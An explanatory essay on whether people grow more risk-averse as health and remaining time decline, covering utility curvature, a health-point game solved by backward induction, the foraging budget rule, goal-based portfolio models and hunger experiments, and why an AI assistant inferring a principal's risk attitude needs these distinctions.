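# How human risk-taking changes with health and remaining time, and how an AI system should model it

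## What risk attitude is, and what it would mean for it to depend on health and time

Risk attitude is how strongly a person prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average outcome, or the reverse. Economists measure it with lotteries and insurance choices, psychologists measure it with games, and biologists look for its counterpart in foraging animals. *Context-Dependent Risk Aversion* (Cuevas Rivera, Ott et al., 2018) reports that most experiments on people have treated it as a fixed trait, although the preference for safe or risky options seems to shift with the situation. Bodily health and remaining time are two obvious possible causes. An AI system that makes decisions for someone needs to know whether they affect risk attitude, because a person's choices in one condition may be a poor guide to what they want in another.

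### One gamble and its certainty equivalent

A lottery ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.4 and $400 with probability 0.6 has an average payoff, or expected value, of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 400 = $280. Its certainty equivalent is the sure payment that its owner would find exactly as good as the ticket. The owner is risk-averse if that payment is less than $280, risk-neutral if it is exactly $280, and risk-seeking if it is more. Economists call the expected value minus the certainty equivalent the risk premium. It is the amount a risk-averse person would give up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty.

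A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that the person chooses the option with the highest expected number. The worked solutions in *Exercises*, a set of course problems on decisions under uncertainty, use the square root of the payoff. The $100 and $400 prizes then have utilities of 10 and 20, and the ticket has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16. The sure amount whose square root is 16 is $256, so the risk premium is $24. The caution comes entirely from the curvature of the function, which gives four times the money only twice the utility. This is the standard account in economics, which *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics* (O'Donoghue and Somerville, 2018) describes as deriving risk aversion from the diminishing worth of extra money.

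Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, supplied the usual way to measure the bend. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, restate it as −u″(w)/u′(w), where w is wealth, u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Multiplying by w gives the coefficient of relative risk aversion. For the square root the coefficient is 0.5 at every level of wealth. Other utility functions give other certainty equivalents for the same $280 ticket:

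| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Utility of an amount y | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (risk-seeking) | y² | $316 |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | y | $280 |
| 0.5 | √y | $256 |
| 1 | log y | $230 |
| 2 | −1/y | $182 |

Holt and Laury measured where people fall on this scale in a widely copied 2002 experiment. They gave subjects ten choices between a safer pair of prizes ($2.00 or $1.60) and a riskier pair ($3.85 or $0.10), with the chance of the higher prize in each pair rising from one in ten to certainty. A risk-neutral subject takes the safer pair four times and then switches. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reports that across conditions 56–81% of subjects were risk-averse, 13–29% neutral and 6–15% risk-seeking, with coefficients centred around 0.3 to 0.5. Estimates from people's spending over time are higher. The preprint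 *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 of them from 92 studies and puts the mean at 1 in economics and at 2 to 7 in finance, after correcting for the tendency of journals to publish large values. The methods differ so much that the gap doesn't prove anyone's attitude changed, but it is a reason to distrust any single number offered as "the" human risk attitude.

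The utility account also has a well-known failure, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices involve the same trade, an 11% chance of $1 million against a 10% chance of $5 million, so no single utility function fits both preferences. The certainty equivalent avoids this problem because it depends only on which sure amount the person finds as good as the gamble.

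A person with a stable utility function can still treat the same bet differently when their wealth changes. Collins points out in *Expected utility theory* that economists usually count outcomes as final wealth, so for someone who owns $100, a coin flip for $10 is a choice between ending with $90 and ending with $110. With square-root utility, this person would pay up to about 25 cents to avoid the flip. If they owned only $20, they would pay up to $1.34. They are more cautious because they have less money, while their coefficient of relative risk aversion stays at 0.5.

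### The claim and its two halves

The hypothesis to test is that people become more risk-averse as their health falls and their time runs out. Nobody writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, seems to have proposed both parts together. The closest model, from *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), describes artificial agents that try to maximise their total expected reward and have to stop when their budget reaches zero. An agent with a low budget plays safe when it has many decisions left and gambles when it has few. If people resembled these agents, the part of the hypothesis about time would be wrong for the people who are worst off.

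So it is better to treat the sentence as two claims:

- **The health claim.** With the time left held fixed, worse health lowers a person's certainty equivalents.
- **The time claim.** With health held fixed, less time left lowers a person's certainty equivalents.

Risk attitude could depend on health, on remaining time, on both, or on neither. Studies of illness have reported both more and less risk-taking, and even a consistent result would not settle whether remaining time matters. The two are often hard to separate because a grave illness both damages health and shortens the expected future. If cancer patients turned out to be unusually cautious, a researcher could not tell from that finding alone whether the cause was pain and weakness or the prospect of fewer years. Thirty-year-olds with chronic back injuries and healthy eighty-five-year-olds would be more informative cases, because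 poor health and a short future don't coincide in them. The effect of one factor may also reverse depending on the other, as the artificial agents illustrate, and then whether risk attitude depends on either factor has no simple yes-or-no answer.

A claim that risk attitude depends on health or remaining time must also specify what is being risked, such as money or years of life. Friedman's *Why Risk Aversion Isn't* describes a patient with a disease that will kill in fifteen years. An operation offers even odds of thirty more years or immediate death, so the average is fifteen years with or without it. Someone who insures their house and car is clearly risk-averse about money, but might still choose the operation, because the value of extra years need not diminish as the value of extra dollars does. A change in how sick people bet with money therefore would not be enough to show how they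 choose between treatments.

### Several meanings of "health" and "time"

"Health" here means the condition of a person's body. Biologists often use an animal's stored energy in its place, and game designers use a counter of "health points". Both are reserves, meaning stocks that end the activity when they run out. Money can be a reserve too. Bodily health can also run out, but it affects what a person can do and enjoy long before that, and winning a bet seldom restores it. An experiment on hungry birds or on players with few health points may reveal a mechanism that also operates in sick people, but showing that it does requires evidence from sick people.

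"Time" may mean years of life, rounds before a deadline, or seconds allowed for one choice. Cuevas Rivera and colleagues' game combines the last two, since each player had eight choices in which to collect enough points and ten seconds for each choice. The effect of time pressure has been studied separately. For instance, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a paper on robots that collaborate with people, cites a 1997 study by Ordonez and Benson on how time constraints affect risky decisions. A hurried person may choose differently just because they have no chance to calculate, which is not evidence about people with few years to live.

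The horizon is the number of decisions or the length of time still to come. A deadline is a fixed end at which results are counted. A game has both, but a human life has a horizon, usually of unknown length, and in most respects no deadline, because nobody totals the results at the end and cancels them if they fall short. This difference matters a good deal for how much we can learn about old age from a points game.

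### State and value function

In the points game, a player who finishes a round's eight choices without exceeding a threshold loses all the points from that round. Suppose the threshold is 930, one choice remains, and the player can take either a 90% chance of 100 points or a 35% chance of 265. These options average 90 and 92.75 points, so ignoring the threshold, the choice is close to a pure test of risk attitude.

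A player with 850 points should take the safer option. It leads to 950 points with probability 0.9, so the player would keep 855 points on average, compared with about 390 for the riskier option. (The game also multiplies the points from successful rounds, but this does not change the comparison.) A player with 700 points would gain nothing from the safer option, because it leads to only 800 points, which is below the threshold. The riskier option leads to 965 points with probability 0.35, or about 338 points on average.

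The state is everything that bears on the decision, which here means the points so far, the threshold, the current offer and the number of choices left. The value function gives the expected total result from a given reserve and horizon if the player makes all later choices well. In this example it is 855 at 850 points and about 338 at 700 points. When more choices remain, a player can work backwards, judging each current option by the value of the states it may lead to.

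### Derived and underlying risk attitude

Suppose a traveller has $20 late at night and the last bus home costs $40. A stranger offers her a coin flip, double or nothing. On average the flip would leave her with the $20 she already has, but she accepts because $20 will not get her home. On another night she has $40, and the stranger offers to flip for $20 of it. She refuses because losing would strand her. Someone who saw only the bets would call her risk-seeking on the first night and risk-averse on the second, though all she wanted on both nights was to get home.

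This is derived risk attitude, meaning caution or boldness that follows from the situation and a fixed goal rather than from liking or disliking risk itself. A commenter on the forum post *the risk aversion pardox* gives an example with higher stakes. If people are told that they will die unless they double their money, almost all of them will look risk-loving, but we would learn very little from this about how they would choose under looser constraints. A well-known version in foraging theory is the budget rule, which predicts that an animal avoids risk when its expected intake covers its needs and seeks risk when it does not.

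Underlying risk attitude is the part of a person's choices about risk that their situation doesn't explain. If someone buys the traveller her ticket and offers her the coin flip again, her answer will be closer to her underlying attitude, but it may still reflect other pressures, such as rent due on Friday. What counts as underlying always depends on how much of the situation the observer has described, and a full description of a sick person's situation would be long.

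Circumstances can also enter through a state-dependent utility function, under which the same outcome is worth more or less depending on the person's condition. A hiking holiday, for example, is worth little to someone who cannot walk. Illness changes attitudes to money gambles only if it changes the shape of the utility curve, making some amounts lose more of their worth than others. The lecture notes *Decision Making under Uncertainty* require any measure of risk aversion to stay the same when every utility is multiplied by the same positive number. If illness halved the worth of every sum of money, the $280 ticket would have an expected utility of 8 instead of 16, but its certainty equivalent would still be $256.

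One recent experiment suggests that a large share of everyday risk-taking can be derived. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simulated race to develop AI could choose a safe or an unsafe way to proceed. Their separately measured risk preferences did not significantly predict unsafe choices, but the state of the race mattered. Players tended to stay with the unsafe option after both sides had used it, and they were more likely to switch to the safe option if their rival had played safe. These results call for some caution because measures of risk preference are noisy, and players may respond to a rival's moves by retaliating or imitating as well as by taking risks.

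### Why a system that learns from choices needs the distinction

Clatterbuck and colleagues have a simple case for why any of this concerns AI. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two diners who agree that a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a dull one, and agree that the chance of a table there is about 50%. One tries his luck and the other books the dull place. An AI assistant that knew only their rankings and the odds could not serve both of them well. It would also need the risk attitude of its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. (Some AI-safety writing uses "risk-averse" for the machine's own attitude. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, for example, proposes training AI systems to value extra resources less and less, so that a modest offer of cooperation would appeal to them more than an attempt at takeover. That is a different subject.)

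An AI system can estimate a principal's risk attitude through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from the choices they make over time. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied this method to a game in which players pump up a balloon to earn more but risk bursting it. Risk-averse players gave more weight than risk-prone players to the results of earlier trials. Part of what looks like a preference for safety may therefore be a tendency to rely on past experience.

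A man recovering from surgery might move his savings out of shares and into a bank account for several reasons. He may hate the worry of a falling market, and so value caution for its own sake. He may have medical bills due next month, and would happily return to shares after paying them. Or he may greatly overestimate the chance of a crash. Such errors are fairly common even when people get quick feedback. Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020), in *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, had people pilot a simulated surveillance drone, with up to eight rounds over each of ten road junctions, and found that many participants flew too cautiously while others flew too much.

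A learning system would see the same transfer to the bank account in all three cases. An assistant that read it as a lasting value would keep the man out of shares for years after the bills were gone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences, however accurately a system infers them, fail to capture the full content of human values. Inferring them accurately is already hard, because to tell the three explanations apart, the assistant needs to know about the surgery, the bills and the man's beliefs about the market, and it needs a model of how each would change his choices.

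## How the danger of running out and a deadline produce caution or boldness

The game below is simple enough that we can calculate exactly when derived risk attitude will look like caution and when it will look like boldness. The player wants only the highest average score.

### A game with health points

In each round the player picks one of two options. "Safe" gives 1 point. "Risky" gives 3 points with probability 0.8; otherwise it gives nothing and the player loses one health point. The game ends when the player runs out of rounds or health points, and the player keeps the score in both cases. The risky option averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points, so a player who considered only the points from the current round would always take it.

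Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last round. Suppose the player has one health point. With one round left, losing it doesn't matter because no rounds follow. The risky option is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points on average and the safe option is worth 1, so the player takes the risk. With two rounds left, the safe option gives 1 point now and leaves a round worth 2.4, for a total of 3.4. The risky option is worth 0.8 × (3 + 2.4) = 4.32, so the player takes the risk again. The calculation for three rounds then uses 4.32 as the value of the two rounds that remain, and so on.

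If V is the value of the rounds after this one, playing safe is worth 1 + V and gambling is worth 0.8 × (3 + V), or 2.4 + 0.8V. Gambling adds 1.4 points now but loses a fifth of V, so the two choices are equal when V is 7. Three further rounds are worth 5.86, so a player with four rounds left gambles. Four further rounds are worth 7.08, so a player with five left does very slightly better by playing safe (8.08 against 8.07). With more than five rounds left, V is larger, so the player plays safe.

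| Rounds left | Value with one health point | Certainty equivalent of the risky option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | risky |
| 2 | 4.32 | 1.92 | risky |
| 3 | 5.86 | 1.54 | risky |
| 4 | 7.08 | 1.23 | risky |
| 5 | 8.08 | 0.98 | safe |
| 6 | 9.08 | 0.78 | safe |
| 10 | 13.08 | −0.02 | safe |

The certainty equivalent is 2.4 − 0.2V. In the last round it equals the gamble's average of 2.4 points, so the player is risk-neutral. With ten rounds left it is below zero, so the player would rather sit the round out for nothing than gamble. Someone who didn't know about the health points would have to explain the choice of a sure point by a curved utility function, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 0.8, even though this player's utility is linear.

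A player with two health points takes the risk at every horizon, because a failure removes only the spare health point, which is always worth less than 7 points. In a very long game, a player who gambles until the first failure plays five rounds on average, four successes and a failure, and earns 12 points, compared with 5 from safe play. The spare is worth a little less than the difference of 7 in a game that may end before the player has used it, so a one-in-five chance of losing it takes away less than the 1.4 points that the risk adds on average. The advantage of taking the risk is very small in long games (about 0.03 points with twenty rounds left), since the player could use the spare later almost as well.

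With ten rounds left, a player who takes every risk at two health points would give something up to avoid risk at one, which fits the health claim. But if the player has one health point throughout, a shorter game leads to more risk-taking, which is the reverse of the time claim.

### Changing what happens to the points

The result about time depends on the player keeping their points when health reaches zero. Suppose instead that reaching zero health erases the score. A player with one health point who plays safe to the end will finish with a total of s points, which is their current score plus the number of rounds left. A successful risk raises this total by 2, because it earns 3 points instead of 1, and a failure reduces it to zero. The risk is worth taking only if 0.8 × (s + 2) is more than s, which requires s to be below 8.

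Someone who starts with no points and ten rounds has a total of 10, so they play safe throughout. Under the original rule, the same person would have played safe for six rounds and then gambled. With no points and five rounds, the total is 5, and the best plan is to take risks until two have succeeded and then stop. This gives 9 points with probability 0.64, or 5.76 on average.

A round of safe play adds one point and uses up one round, so the sum of points and remaining rounds stays the same. The approaching deadline therefore makes no difference to a player who is playing safe. Of two players with the same score, the one with fewer rounds left may be bolder, but only if the score is low. A player with seven or more points never gains by taking a risk, however little time remains.

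Adding a target changes the best choice again. Suppose the player wins a prize for reaching a certain score and gets nothing for falling short. In the last round, a player who is 1 point short plays safe, because the safe option guarantees the prize. A player who is 2 or 3 points short gambles, because 1 point wouldn't be enough. Only the player who is 3 short is risk-seeking in the strict sense, since that player would prefer the gamble even to a sure 2.4 points, the gamble's average. The player who is 2 short would take the sure 2.4 and gambles only because the safe option gives just 1 point.

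With more rounds left, a player needs to take risks only if safe play alone won't reach the target. A player with one health point who is 6 points short can play safe if six rounds remain. With five or four rounds left, one risk has to succeed, so the chance of winning drops to 80%. With three or two left, two risks have to succeed, and the chance is 64%. The deadline makes this player bolder because they have fallen behind, while a player who is on schedule can play safe until the last round.

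The best choices under the three rules, for a player with one health point, are:

| Position | Points kept | Points lost at zero health | Prize for reaching 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds left, 0 points | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 rounds left, 8 points | risky | safe | safe |
| 1 round left, 8 points | risky | safe | risky |
| 2 rounds left, 5 points | risky | risky | risky |

So a low reserve leads to caution when much of the future is at stake, while the effect of a deadline depends on the payoff rule. The rule that best fits a human life depends partly on what the person is risking. When someone dies, their savings pass to heirs, much as the player keeps the points, but they can no longer take the trip they were saving for.

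A target can also arise without anyone setting it, if people compare their results. Roos, Carr and Nau (2010), in *Evolution of State-Dependent Risk Preferences*, simulated populations whose members each choose twice between a sure 4 points and an even chance of 8 or nothing. Every strategy averages 8 points. One strategy is to gamble first, then play safe after a win or gamble again after a loss. It ends with 12 points half the time, 8 a quarter of the time and nothing a quarter of the time. A player who always plays safe ends with 8, so the strategy beats that player half the time and loses only a quarter of the time.

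The strategy of playing safe after success and gambling after failure spreads at the expense of both constant safety and constant gambling when individuals copy anyone who did even slightly better. It has no advantage when the chance of copying grows in proportion to the difference in points, because it loses less often but by more. The strategy could therefore spread through imitation even though it earns nobody a higher average. Roos and colleagues also found that it had an advantage under every intermediate copying rule they considered, and experiments on human imitation give some support to both of the extreme rules.

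### The budget rule

A small bird in winter needs enough food to survive the night. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of risk in foraging animals to Caraco and colleagues, who offered yellow-eyed juncos a choice between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave a varying number with the same average. The birds preferred the constant feeder when their energy budget was high and the variable one when it was low. Stephens formalised this pattern as the budget rule in 1981.

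The reasoning is short. Suppose that the animal's total intake by dusk roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the animal dies if the total is below a requirement R. Then

chance of falling short = Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If μ is above R, the fraction is negative, and a larger σ brings it closer to zero and so raises the danger. If μ is below R, a larger σ lowers the danger, because only unusual luck can save the animal and a variable food source offers more of it.

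For example, let the requirement be 40 seeds, and let the animal choose between a steady source with a standard deviation of 5 and a variable source with a standard deviation of 10. Both sources have the same mean:

| Expected intake | Chance of falling short, steady source | Chance of falling short, variable source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 35 | 84% | 69% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 16% | 31% |
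| 70 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The table also illustrates a later correction to the budget rule. Lim and colleagues, as summarised by De Agrò and colleagues, argue that the best degree of risk-taking varies continuously with an animal's budget, rather than switching between caution and boldness as biologists have often assumed. They add that an animal with a very low or very high budget should again be indifferent. In the table, the choice of source makes almost no difference when the expected intake is 10 or 70 seeds. It matters most when the expected intake is about 7 seeds above or below the requirement, where it changes the chance of survival by 16 percentage points. An experimenter who compared a starving animal with a well-fed one might therefore find no difference and wrongly reject the rule.

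The rule is easy to over-apply because it covers only one requirement at one deadline. Animals may also look cautious for reasons unrelated to their reserves. De Agrò and colleagues took black garden ants from colonies that had gone four days without food and trained each ant to link one scent with a constant sugar solution (0.55 molar) and another with a solution that alternated between 0.1 and 1.0 molar. The average concentrations were equal, but 58 of 64 ants chose the constant one.

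One explanation is that ants perceive sweetness roughly on a logarithmic scale. The difference between 0.1 and 0.55 then seems much larger than the difference between 0.55 and 1.0, so a source that alternates between 0.1 and 1.0 seems worse than a constant 0.55. The researchers tested this by offering a constant 0.3 against a source alternating between 0.1 and 0.9, whose average on that scale is also 0.3. The preference for the constant source disappeared (about 54% chose it, no different from chance). Because a colony pools its food, an unlucky worker doesn't starve as an unlucky junco might, so the ants are not much evidence against the budget rule in birds. But they show that caution in a hungry animal need not come from any calculation about running out.

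### Protecting what remains

Foraging animals also have to avoid predators, and how much risk they should take depends on how much they would lose by dying. In 1994 the mathematician Colin Clark named the asset-protection principle: the more future reproduction an animal can expect, the more it should do to stay alive. A well-fed animal with a breeding season ahead should leave a rich but exposed feeding place sooner than a starving one.

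The same principle applies to the health-point game. The asset is V, the value of the remaining rounds, and taking a risk with one health point left loses a fifth of it on average. If zero health wipes out the score, the asset also includes the points already scored, so a player with a high score stays safe to the end under that rule but not under the original one.

A starving animal is bold because it has little future left to protect, while a player in poor condition is cautious because they still have a lot to lose. When a player with ten rounds left goes from two health points to one, the value of the game falls from about 19 points to 13, and the next failure will lose those 13 points.

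Illness can do either of these things, or both. It can bring a person to the point where one more setback would be fatal, which favours caution, and it can shorten their future, which favours boldness if nothing they already have is at stake. A player who goes from two health points and ten rounds to one health point and three rounds carries on gambling as before. So the theory doesn't give one prediction for sick people. We would need to know how much protection the illness has removed and how much future it has left. (The same applies to money, where a young person's future earnings may act as the spare health point.)

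### Budgets and horizons in general

In the health-point game, score and survival are separate. In many real cases, a single quantity serves as both. For example, a trader's profits and losses go into one account, and the trader is out of business when it runs out. The same is true of the agents that Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyse, since every gain or loss changes their budget. An agent cannot lose more than it has, so an agent with a budget of 10 that faces a loss of 100 loses only 10.

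The value of any position is then the sum of two terms. The limited-liability term is the expected reward from the current decision, with losses capped at the budget. It favours risk because the agent doesn't bear losses beyond its budget. The survival term is the expected value of later decisions, counting only outcomes in which the agent can continue, so it favours caution. The health-point game has no cap on losses, but the corresponding terms are 2.4 and 0.8V for the risky option and 1 and V for the safe one.

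In one of their examples, limited liability alone can make an agent look risk-seeking. The agent chooses between a sure gain of 1 and a fair coin flip for a gain or loss of 10, which averages zero. With a budget of 4 and one decision left, the agent can lose only 4, so for it the flip averages 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, and it takes the flip. It does so at any budget below 8. The agent is still maximising an average, but it caps the loss at its budget, while an outsider would count the full 10.

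In another example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves if satisfaction reaches zero. Asking vaguely for more detail always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If satisfaction is at 10 and only one answer remains, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9, and it gives the very detailed answer. When the conversation is long and the user is impatient, it asks vague questions instead and builds satisfaction slowly. The policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed stop using the very detailed answer once the horizon passes a length somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

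They also prove more generally that an agent with a large enough budget always chooses the option with the highest average reward, and that the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. In the proof, a sufficient budget is the largest possible gain or loss in one round multiplied by the number of rounds left. No run of bad luck could ruin an agent with that much, so it doesn't need to consider survival when choosing.

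For low budgets there is a condition under which the agent picks whatever is most likely to keep it in play for one more round. Let β be the amount by which the safest option improves the chance of surviving the round, and ε the immediate reward that the agent gives up by choosing it. Let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest values that the remaining rounds can have for an agent still in play. The agent chooses safety if

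β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max.

(The printed theorem defines ε with the opposite sign, but the proof uses the version given here.) In the health-point game with one health point, β is 0.2, ε is 1.4, and both values are V, so the condition becomes 0.2 ≥ 1.4/V, or V ≥ 7, which is the same break-even value as before. With two health points, neither option can end the game in a single round, so β is zero and the condition fails.

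The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the argument extending it to long horizons is partly informal. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that the gap between v_max and v_min grows more slowly because agents can usually escape from a low budget in a few rounds. The right-hand side of the condition then shrinks, so even a small improvement in survival justifies playing safe. These assumptions seem reasonable for many problems, but the second would fail if a low budget were very hard to escape.

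A related theorem gives a condition under which the agent chooses the option that gives it the best chance of surviving to the end of the horizon. The agent does so if the increase in that chance, multiplied by its current budget, is at least as large as the return it gives up, counting only the runs in which it survives. The condition includes the budget because the agent loses it if ruined, so this is another case of asset protection.

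The theorem on boldness applies to budgets so small that any loss would be ruinous. Options are compared only by their upside, which is the sum of each possible gain multiplied by its probability. In the final round, the agent takes the option with the best upside if it leads every other option by at least the size of the budget. As the budget approaches zero, any lead is enough. In earlier rounds the lead has to be larger, because it must also make up for the future the agent puts at risk.

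In these theorems, "risk-averse" means choosing the best chance of survival, and "risk-seeking" means choosing the best upside however bad the downside is. Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that these definitions differ from the usual ones, which concern the curvature of a utility function, and that the labels can overlap. In the last round of the health-point game, the risky option has both the highest average and the best upside, so a player who takes it would count as both risk-neutral and risk-seeking, though by the certainty equivalent the player is only risk-neutral.

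One sentence in the paper is also hard to reconcile with the rest. It associates caution with large budgets and long horizons, but under the theorem on large budgets those agents are risk-neutral, and the paper's discussion associates caution with low resources and long horizons. The discussion's version is the better one to use because it agrees with the health-point game. The whole analysis assumes a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly, and experiments would be needed to show whether people behave this way. If someone else has to bear the losses beyond the budget, the agent's interests will conflict with theirs.

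### Investors with a goal and a date

Investors face similar choices, with shares as the risky option and a savings account as the safe one. Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026), in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, build on a formula that Browne published in 1999 for the best achievable chance of reaching a fixed sum by a fixed date:

chance of success = Φ(Φ⁻¹(w/g) + γ√T).

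w/g is the share of the goal that the investor's money would cover by the deadline if it earned only the safe rate, T is the number of years left, and γ is the Sharpe ratio, the extra return on shares divided by their volatility. If w/g is 0.5 and the Sharpe ratio is 0.5, the investor has a 69% chance of reaching the goal with one year left, 84% with four years and 98% with sixteen.

The portfolio behind these chances becomes riskier as time runs out. For an investor with a given fraction of the goal, the best holding of shares is inversely proportional to the square root of the time left. If shares have a volatility of 16% a year, an investor with half the goal should hold about 1.2 times their wealth in shares with sixteen years left, 2.5 times with four years and 5 times with one year, borrowing to do it. An investor with 90% of the goal and one year left should hold only about 1.2 times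 their wealth in shares, and one who has all of it should hold none. This is a continuous version of the target game, and here too falling a little short is no better than losing everything.

Campbell and colleagues add a second goal, which is to cover an emergency, such as a medical bill or a job loss, that may come at any time and that the household must pay for in full if it can. They set the emergency at about $30,000 and the retirement goal at $4.125 million for a high-income household, and weight the two goals equally. If a household starts at 25 with $100,000, its chances of meeting the two goals average about 0.85. A household that starts at 50 needs about $1.07 million to reach the same average.

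The effect of a deadline on risk-taking depends on wealth. Households with less than the cost of the emergency take the largest risk the model allows (five times their wealth in shares), whatever their age. Just above that level, risk-taking drops sharply, and households with less time before retirement may even take less risk than those with more, presumably because retirement is out of reach and the emergency money is worth protecting. Only households some way above the threshold take clearly more risk when they have less time to catch up. A person could pass through all of these conditions in one career, so their risk-taking could rise, fall or stay the same as their wealth or remaining time changed, even if their preferences did not.

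How much risk a household takes also depends on whether it can decline to pay at the deadline. In another calculation, a household with about $36,000 saves for a $124,000 college bill due in eighteen years, giving one-tenth of the weight to paying for college and the rest to covering emergencies. One month before the bill is due, if no emergency has occurred, a household that may decline to pay holds on average about 30 percentage points more of its wealth in shares than one that has promised to pay if it can. For the household that promised, a good investment return could oblige it to pay the bill and use up its emergency money.

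Boldness near the deadline largely disappears if falling short still earns partial credit. *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (Liang, Strub and colleagues, 2026) models an investor who wants to reach a goal as early as possible but also values whatever fraction of it they have at the deadline. As the deadline approaches, an investor who is well behind is unlikely to reach the goal, and one who is close gains almost nothing by reaching it slightly early. Both therefore drift towards the portfolio they would have chosen without a goal.

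How much investors end up holding in shares depends on how they value partial success. If they value it as the square root of the fraction of the goal achieved, they end up with about 147% of their wealth in shares, however far behind they are. With a different utility function, investors who are further behind still take more risk relative to their wealth. Those who started with 30%, 50% and 80% of the goal end up with about 122%, 73% and 46% of their wealth in shares. But these percentages stay almost constant over the final stretch, whereas an all-or-nothing investor's would keep rising.

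Liang and colleagues also consider an investor with a goal and no deadline. If the safe interest rate is zero, this investor never sells all their shares, because cash would never reach the goal. In ordinary theory, a risk-averse investor sells them all if the market becomes volatile enough. If shares return 9% a year on average and the investor with a goal discounts later success at 5% a year, their best holding remains above 110% of their wealth however volatile the market becomes. A small improvement in the average return can even lead them to hold fewer shares, since they can reach the goal in a reasonable time with less risk.

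## Experiments that vary hunger, reserves and deadlines

The theory allows for both caution and boldness when people run low on resources or time, so we need experiments to find out which they show. Researchers can't make volunteers ill or shorten their lives, but they can keep them hungry for a morning, put them in a game where good gambles are scarce, or give them eight choices in which to reach a target. Of these, only hunger changes the body, and missing breakfast is much milder than being ill.

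### Hunger

In *Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans* (2010), Symmonds, Emmanuel and colleagues tested 19 healthy men on three mornings, a week apart. Each man arrived after a 14-hour fast and later ate a meal of 2,066 kilocalories, which is most of a day's food. Each morning he made 200 choices between two lotteries, once before the meal, once just after it and once an hour after it. The order of the three timings was random. The prizes ranged from £0 to £100, and the riskier lottery in a pair usually had the higher average payout.

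The men chose the riskier lottery 37.4% of the time when fasting and 2.8 percentage points more often just after eating (p = 0.007). Expressed as a certainty equivalent, the value they placed on an even chance of £30 or nothing rose from £8.45 when fasting to £9.40 just after the meal. If hunger can stand in for poor health, this result slightly supports the health claim.

An hour after the meal, the average difference in risky choices was no longer significant, but each man's change depended on ghrelin, a hormone that rises with hunger and falls after eating. Men whose ghrelin had dropped a lot took fewer risks than when fasting, and those whose ghrelin had dropped only a little took more (r² = 0.22 in 18 men). This fits the budget rule, because a large drop signals that intake is covering the body's needs.

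The meal made the men bolder on average at first, but an hour later the men it had satisfied most had become more cautious. Symmonds and colleagues attribute the early effect to satiation. In their account, more food is worth almost nothing to someone who has just eaten 2,000 kilocalories, so he becomes indifferent to risk in food and carries that attitude over to money. They had expected both effects, but a theory with two mechanisms that have opposite effects could accommodate almost any result. Stored energy had a more limited role. Men with higher levels of leptin, a hormone that tracks body fat, became bolder just after eating, but body fat did not predict how cautious a man was when fasting.

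Hungry people took more risks on average in a larger experiment. Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, tested 55 people twice, once after a full lunch and once after at least four hours without food or drink. In each session, participants made 450 choices between a small sure amount of money, water or a snack and a lottery for more of the same thing. A typical money choice was between $2 for certain and a 38% chance of $10. To make the food and water matter, the researchers paid out one randomly drawn choice of each type, then kept everyone in the laboratory for two hours with nothing else to eat or drink.

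People chose the lottery 49% of the time when hungry and 45% after lunch. For money alone, the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.064), although it was significant when the researchers fitted a single utility function to everyone's choices. The fitted coefficient of relative risk aversion for money was 0.41 after lunch and 0.35 when hungry. For an even chance of $30 or nothing, these values imply certainty equivalents of about $9.30 after lunch and $10.30 when hungry. This change is almost the same size as the one just after the meal in the earlier experiment, but in the opposite direction.

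Levy and colleagues replicated the earlier ghrelin result but not the average change just after the meal, although they present their average as a replication. Hunger also made food worth more relative to money in their experiment. This alone would not affect a choice between a sure snack and a lottery for more snacks, but the shape of the utility curve also changed slightly.

The four-point average combines increases and decreases in risk-taking, because hunger seemed to move everyone towards moderate risk aversion. According to the line the researchers fitted across individuals, someone who chose 20% of the lotteries after lunch would choose about 36% when hungry, while someone who chose 80% would drop to about 67%. People who chose slightly more than half the lotteries after lunch would hardly change.

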